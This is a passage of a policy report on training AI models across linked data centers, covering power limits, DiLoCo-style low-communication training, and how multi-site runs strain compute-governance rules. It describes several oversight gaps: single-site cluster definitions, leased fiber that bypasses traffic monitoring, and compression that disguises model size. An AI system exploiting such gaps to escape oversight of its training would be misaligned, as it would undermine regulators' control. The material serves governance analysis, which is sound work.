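Linking sites is worth the trouble only if one campus can't get power quickly enough. In December 2025, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck in America than almost everyone thinks. Growth at the largest sites supports their view. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* shows that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the power needed to train frontier models was doubling about once a year. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity has doubled faster, every seven months, presumably because newer chips do more work per watt.

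Companies also get around slow grid connections. They build in states such as Texas, where gas is plentiful and rules are lighter, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and some start with their own generators. Epoch AI (2025) found that a gigawatt-scale data center can take two years or less to build. Modern Power Systems reports a forecast by Epoch and EPRI, an electricity research institute, that a leading training run could need more than 4 GW by 2030. If the largest site grew from Atlanta's 636 MW at the recent pace, it would pass 4 GW in the second half of 2028. Atlanta's capacity is a cautious starting point because SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was the largest AI data center by November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

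The trend may not continue. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest American utility, said in 2024 that some locations could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work". Epoch AI's October 2025 report says that requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process, and that Epoch knew of no planned AI data center that would generate more than 1 GW off the grid. The highest-capacity American transmission lines carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. The Information reports that power for the most ambitious sites is arriving much more slowly than the announcements suggested.

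Splitting a training run across linked sites would not by itself avoid these delays, because all 23 sites in Epoch's design need at least 300 MW and would fall into the same slow category of requests. A 10 GW run would need 50 sites to keep each one at 200 MW. Splitting the run saves time only where there is already spare power near a site, or where a utility will connect a data center sooner if its operator agrees to cut power use at peak times. Epoch cites an estimate that the American grid could supply 76 GW to data centers that cut their use for 22 hours a year.

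Fairwater Wisconsin suggests that the grid isn't always the slowest part, either. The regional grid operator was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load there in 2026, about four times the IT power running in July. Cooling explains some of the difference, but unfinished construction probably explains more.

Epoch expects companies to build the largest campuses they can and to link sites only when they have no better option. Links add points of failure, and running fiber between states takes many permits. A single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that need much more communication. But Epoch thinks companies will prefer several linked sites for clusters above 10 GW.

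### Exchanging updates less often

Dedicated links are also unnecessary if the sites need to communicate only occasionally. DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps. Site i ends with its own version, θᵢ.
3. The sites average their total changes, θᵢ − θ, use the average to update θ, and start again.

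Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo worked with H, the number of training steps between exchanges, as high as 500 and only a small loss of performance. In the trillion-parameter example, with 20-second steps, the sites would then exchange 2 terabytes every 2.8 hours, an average of 1.6 Gb/s. One HyperPort could carry 2,000 times as much.

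The average doesn't show that the exchange still happens all at once. Over a 10 Gb/s connection, it would take 27 minutes while the chips waited. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, exchanges different parts of the model at different times while training continues, and sends each number in 4 bits. Other methods send only the largest changes and save the rest for later.

This is less efficient than ordinary training, and the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one copy to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5, according to Epoch. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, two sites need about 14% more computation for the same result, 23 sites need 1.8 times as much, and 10,000 small sites need 6 times as much. These are rough extrapolations, and the real penalty at large scale could be smaller or larger.

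The largest training runs completed over the internet by the end of 2025 used about a thousandth of the computation behind Grok 4. Prime Intellect, a company that pools computers over the internet, used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. Its computers worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates. Nous Research's Consilience had 40 billion parameters, and Covenant AI was training a model with 72 billion.

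Epoch thinks training over the internet is technically feasible at the frontier, and that these networks lag because they can't gather enough chips. Their largest runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but Epoch doubts they will catch up this decade. A company with several large data centers already has the chips, so it could test the same methods at a much larger scale.

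Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for fast links. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Remote sites can generate the attempts with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date, then send back only text. When INTELLECT-2 was trained, the computers generating attempts did four times as much computation as those updating the model. A company that uses more of its computing power this way gains less from a link like Jericho4's.

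### The price of bandwidth and the price of delay

For a company that owns its sites, fiber looks much cheaper than lost computation. Epoch estimates the capital cost of the two Fairwater sites at $38 billion. If DiLoCo needs 14% more computation with two sites, it wastes about an eighth of that equipment, worth nearly $5 billion. At Epoch's prices, a new 1,100-kilometer cable would cost about $66 million before optical equipment. Low-communication methods would have to waste almost no computation to compete with the cable. They make more sense for groups that can't build or lease dedicated fiber. People who want to oversee AI training worry about these methods because such groups can use them.

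Waiting for power also sets a company back, by a factor of 2.2 in six months if frontier training computation keeps growing fivefold a year. But linking sites saves less time than the added capacity suggests. Joining Wisconsin to Atlanta gives Microsoft a cluster 58% larger than Atlanta alone, and the record size for a single site grows by that much in under seven months. At that rate, linking two equal sites is equivalent to ten months of growth, and linking Epoch's 23 sites would be equivalent to nearly four years if they were all the same size. Linking therefore matters most to a company that can assemble many large sites, or one whose main campus has stopped growing.

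The case for linked sites depends mainly on whether several sites of a few hundred megawatts each can get power much sooner than a single site of several gigawatts. The bandwidth is affordable, and Nvidia's test suggests that the training would work, though nobody appears to have published a run with 100,000 GPUs in regions 1,000 kilometers apart. The case for Jericho4 would weaken if a developer trained a frontier model across sites that exchanged data only every hundred steps and lost just a percent or two of its computation.

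## What multi-site training means for compute governance

Compute governance is the oversight of AI through the chips, clusters and amount of computation it needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that this appeals to regulators because large training runs need buildings and power that outsiders can detect, and because governments can restrict chip sales. How linked sites affect this oversight depends on who runs them.

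Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two kinds of training that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, also called multi-site training, one organization coordinates a run across data centers that are far apart. They cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. In decentralized training, many contributors pool their computers without a central coordinator, usually over the ordinary internet. Here they cite INTELLECT-1, although they say no project had yet completely removed central coordination.

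Jericho4 serves multi-site training. Decentralized training doesn't need it, because methods such as DiLoCo work over ordinary connections. A regulator could order Microsoft to stop a training run across its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, but in a true peer-to-peer network there would be nobody to order, and training would continue when individual machines dropped out.

Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that low-communication training could undermine rules that rely on finding large clusters, so regulators would need countermeasures such as chip tracking. That problem would exist without Jericho4. The chip matters more for rules about very large sites, when it links several of them to work as one.

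### Definitions that stop at one data center

Linked sites complicate rules that apply to a single location. The clearest example is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required companies to report large computing clusters to the government. A cluster counted only if its machines were in one data center, had network connections of over 100 Gb/s, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. That is roughly the combined speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the 16-bit precision common in training.

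Suppose a company used Jericho4 to join two sites that could each perform 0.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Together they would exceed the threshold by 20%, and a single HyperPort would provide 32 times the bandwidth in the definition. But neither site would have counted as a reportable cluster.

The order also covered training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, which narrowed the gap. If the two sites ran at 40% of their theoretical speed, a joint run would pass that threshold in 24 days. The government would mostly have missed computing capacity that a company owned but had not yet committed to a large run.

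The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 avoid the problem by counting the total computation used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate the model and report serious incidents. SB 53 sets transparency and reporting duties above 10²⁶ operations. Neither threshold depends on where the computation takes place, so splitting a run across 23 sites doesn't change whether it counts.

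A U.S. rule of November 2026 goes further and adds up the capacity of linked sites. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, wrote that the rule should stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments, a practice it calls "remote access" (BIS, 2026). Since 2009 the bureau had held that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

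Under the new rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

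Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", meaning facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites with 500 H100s each would together exceed the threshold, even if they were 100 kilometers apart.

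| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | Effect of using linked sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order, clusters (revoked) | Speed of machines in one data center | 10²⁰ operations per second | Each site counts separately |
| 2023 US order, training runs (revoked) | Computation in a training run | 10²⁶ operations | None |
| EU AI Act | Computation used to train a model | 10²⁵ operations | None |
| California SB 53 | Computation used to train a model | 10²⁶ operations | None |
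| November 2026 US rule | Computing power provided to companies from China and certain other countries | 12 million TPP | Sites count together |

The one-site definition was thus a drafting choice that regulators can change. It is less clear how closely two sites must be connected in training before they count as linked. Sites that exchange updates at every training step would surely qualify, but sites that exchange them every few hours might not. Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster recommends that they address how it adds up capacity.

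### Large sites are still easy to find

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, think fears about training across several data centers are overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, which counts multi-site training as "decentralized", they argue that governments could still track the companies involved. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier training, even across several locations. Governments could follow their chip purchases, and cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of computing power.

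The sites themselves are also conspicuous. Kryś and colleagues equate 100 MW with the electricity use of about 80,000 households. By that measure, the smallest sites in Epoch's 10 GW design, at 300 MW, would each use as much electricity as about 240,000 households. They would also need building permits and grid or gas connections. Rahman agrees that power-grid monitoring and satellite images can track frontier-scale data centers.

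Transformer argues, less convincingly, that connecting many sites with fiber would take large construction projects that are easy to track. WhiteFiber leased its fiber, and Kryś and colleagues point to vast amounts of unused fiber already in the ground in the United States. Sites are therefore much easier to find than the links between them.

Training across several sites makes it harder to add up the computation in a training run. Power data might show that Microsoft's sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin are both busy, but not whether they are training one model or two. If Atlanta and Wisconsin's first building were training a model together, an inspector who counted only Atlanta's 636 MW would miss over a third of the run. Laws based on total computation mostly depend on developers' own figures, and Ansari finds that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has an independent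 technical way to check those figures.

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on AI chips to remain effective. New training methods let developers arrange their chips differently but don't reduce the number they need, and whoever has the most chips can adopt the same methods. The most advanced chips also remain expensive, partly because fast memory often makes up nearly half their cost. Splitting a training run across sites can increase the demand for chips, because methods such as DiLoCo waste some computation.

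Links between sites could still help a country that has few advanced chips. If it has 200,000 of them split equally among ten sites, its largest training run can use only 20,000 without links, but could use them all with good links. Export controls would still limit the total, though having chips in different places would be less of a disadvantage. The GeoPipe experiment, which joined Huawei chips at three sites, was a small step toward this.

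Reinforcement learning could also weaken the argument from visibility. Transformer notes that developers might be able to do it without large facilities or major fiber projects.

### Controlling the network hardware

Since links between data centers are hard to find, a government might try to control the equipment at each end. Export controls work best on products with few suppliers. Two American companies, Broadcom and Cisco, sell deep-buffer router chips with a capacity of 51.2 Tb/s, and TSMC, which manufactures Jericho4, also makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

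The network restrictions in Ansari's review, however, concern links between AI chips. One proposal, from a Commerce Department request for comment, would limit communication outside an approved group of chips, or pod, to less than 1 gigabyte per second. Ansari rates limits built into chips as speculative because no such chips exist, and quotes a warning that progress in distributed training makes the long-term usefulness of these limits "increasingly questionable". Limits on cluster size, imposed from outside the chip, look more feasible.

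Ansari also found no quantitative analysis of what bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training but allow other supercomputing. A rough calculation suggests that 1 GB/s is too high to prevent it. If the limit applied to each chip, a pod of 256 chips could send 256 GB/s, and a 2-terabyte update would take about 8 seconds, a tolerable delay when a training step takes 20 seconds. A much lower limit would slow training more, but it would also hinder scientific computing.

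The United States has already tried a bandwidth criterion. Its first broad controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered only those that could exchange data at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia then made versions of its chips with slower connections for China, and the government dropped the criterion a year later.

Controls on long-distance routers would probably work even less well. Linking two sites takes little equipment, since one HyperPort could carry the updates of a trillion-parameter model. Telecom and cloud companies use similar routers for ordinary traffic, so a strict control would affect many buyers who don't train AI. A buyer who couldn't get Jericho4 could combine five or six Jericho2 chips for the same capacity, or buy Huawei's routers.

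Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls focus instead on networking inside servers and on the speed of the chips' memory. Tensor parallelism needs very fast links between nearby chips, and Kryś and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a method like DiLoCo can reduce that need. A developer without fast links inside its servers would have a harder problem than one without a fast link between cities.

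Existing US controls on AI chips probably don't cover Jericho4. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the main class, 3A090.a, covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP relative to chip area) of at least 5.92. The definition doesn't include bandwidth, so a chip that mainly forwards packets would presumably fall outside the class.

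Jericho4's export classification is unclear. Its encryption engines might bring it under separate controls on encryption products. Customers can look up a part's export code in Broadcom's *GoClass*, but Broadcom's announcements of Jericho4 do not give the chip's code, and no other public document seems to.

The November 2026 rule does not appear to cover networking equipment either. Morrison Foerster's summary lists AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related items such as encryption products that also meet the limits for AI chips. The control on remote access excludes HBM, which has its own class. The rule can still affect the owner of a Jericho4 link, because joining two data centers can push their combined computing power over the threshold.

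The same rule removes the export-control classification for AI model weights (the model's learned parameters). The classification came from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government said in May 2025 it would not enforce. It could have complicated training across a border, because the sites continually send each other the information needed to update the weights.

### What an encrypted link reveals

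Governance papers say little about encryption on links between data centers, but some consequences follow from how MACsec and IPsec work. Someone monitoring the fiber could see only the volume and timing of the traffic. If 2 terabytes crossed in each direction every 20 seconds, they could guess that the sites were training a model with about a trillion parameters. They couldn't tell whether the model was for biology or customer service, or whether its developer had tested it for dangerous abilities. If the developer compressed the updates or spread them evenly over each training step, the size estimate would also be unreliable.

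The capacity of the link is firmer evidence than its traffic. Two sites with only 10 Gb/s between them can't exchange full 2-terabyte updates after every 20-second step. Under an inspection agreement, inspectors could count the ports and fibers at each site and work out how closely the sites could work together, without reading any data.

Inspectors would have to check content at the ends of the link, where the data are not encrypted. An operator could give a monitor the encryption keys, but then the monitor might be able to copy the model. Even decrypted updates would reveal little about the training data or the purpose of the run, so inspectors would need records from the servers.

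Ansari describes how a trusted execution environment could provide such records without exposing the model. This protected part of a chip can produce signed evidence about the software it runs, so a developer could in principle use it to prove that a run stayed below a computation limit. Ansari thinks the technology still needs research before regulators can rely on it for AI chips, because the version for Nvidia's H100 did not support work across several GPUs. On-site inspections are possible now, but they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. For a multi-site run, inspectors would also have to match records from every site.

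Regulators would probably still want developers to encrypt their links. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that the weights of the largest open models take up about 1 terabyte. If a developer sent that much data through a HyperPort without encryption, someone tapping the fiber could copy it in 2.5 seconds. *The Closing Window* also says that nobody can yet verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model.

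Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to the development of more advanced AI. The paper is about how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, for example through a treaty that bans training above a certain amount of computation. If distributed training made small, unmonitored clusters useful for training above that limit, governments could limit the memory of those clusters or start monitoring clusters at a smaller size. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or have intelligence agencies search for secret training runs.

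Barnett warns that skilled adversaries might defeat traffic monitoring. Internet providers would also miss many links of the kind Jericho4 serves. A company that leases bare fiber supplies the equipment at both ends, so its traffic never passes through a provider's routers. Lowering the size threshold for monitoring would not help with these links, since the sites they connect are already large.

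Barnett's broader recommendations are more useful for linked sites because several of them apply to chips instead of buildings. Barnett recommends that governments locate existing AI chips, require location tracking in new ones, and develop ways to monitor what chips are doing. They should also keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, require developers to report on their models' capabilities, and begin talks on verification, especially between the United States and China. Barnett would also have small buyers rent computing power remotely instead of buying chips, so that most chips stay in a few large data centers. Governments could then keep a register of those data centers, but they would also need to record which ones have links fast enough to train a model together.
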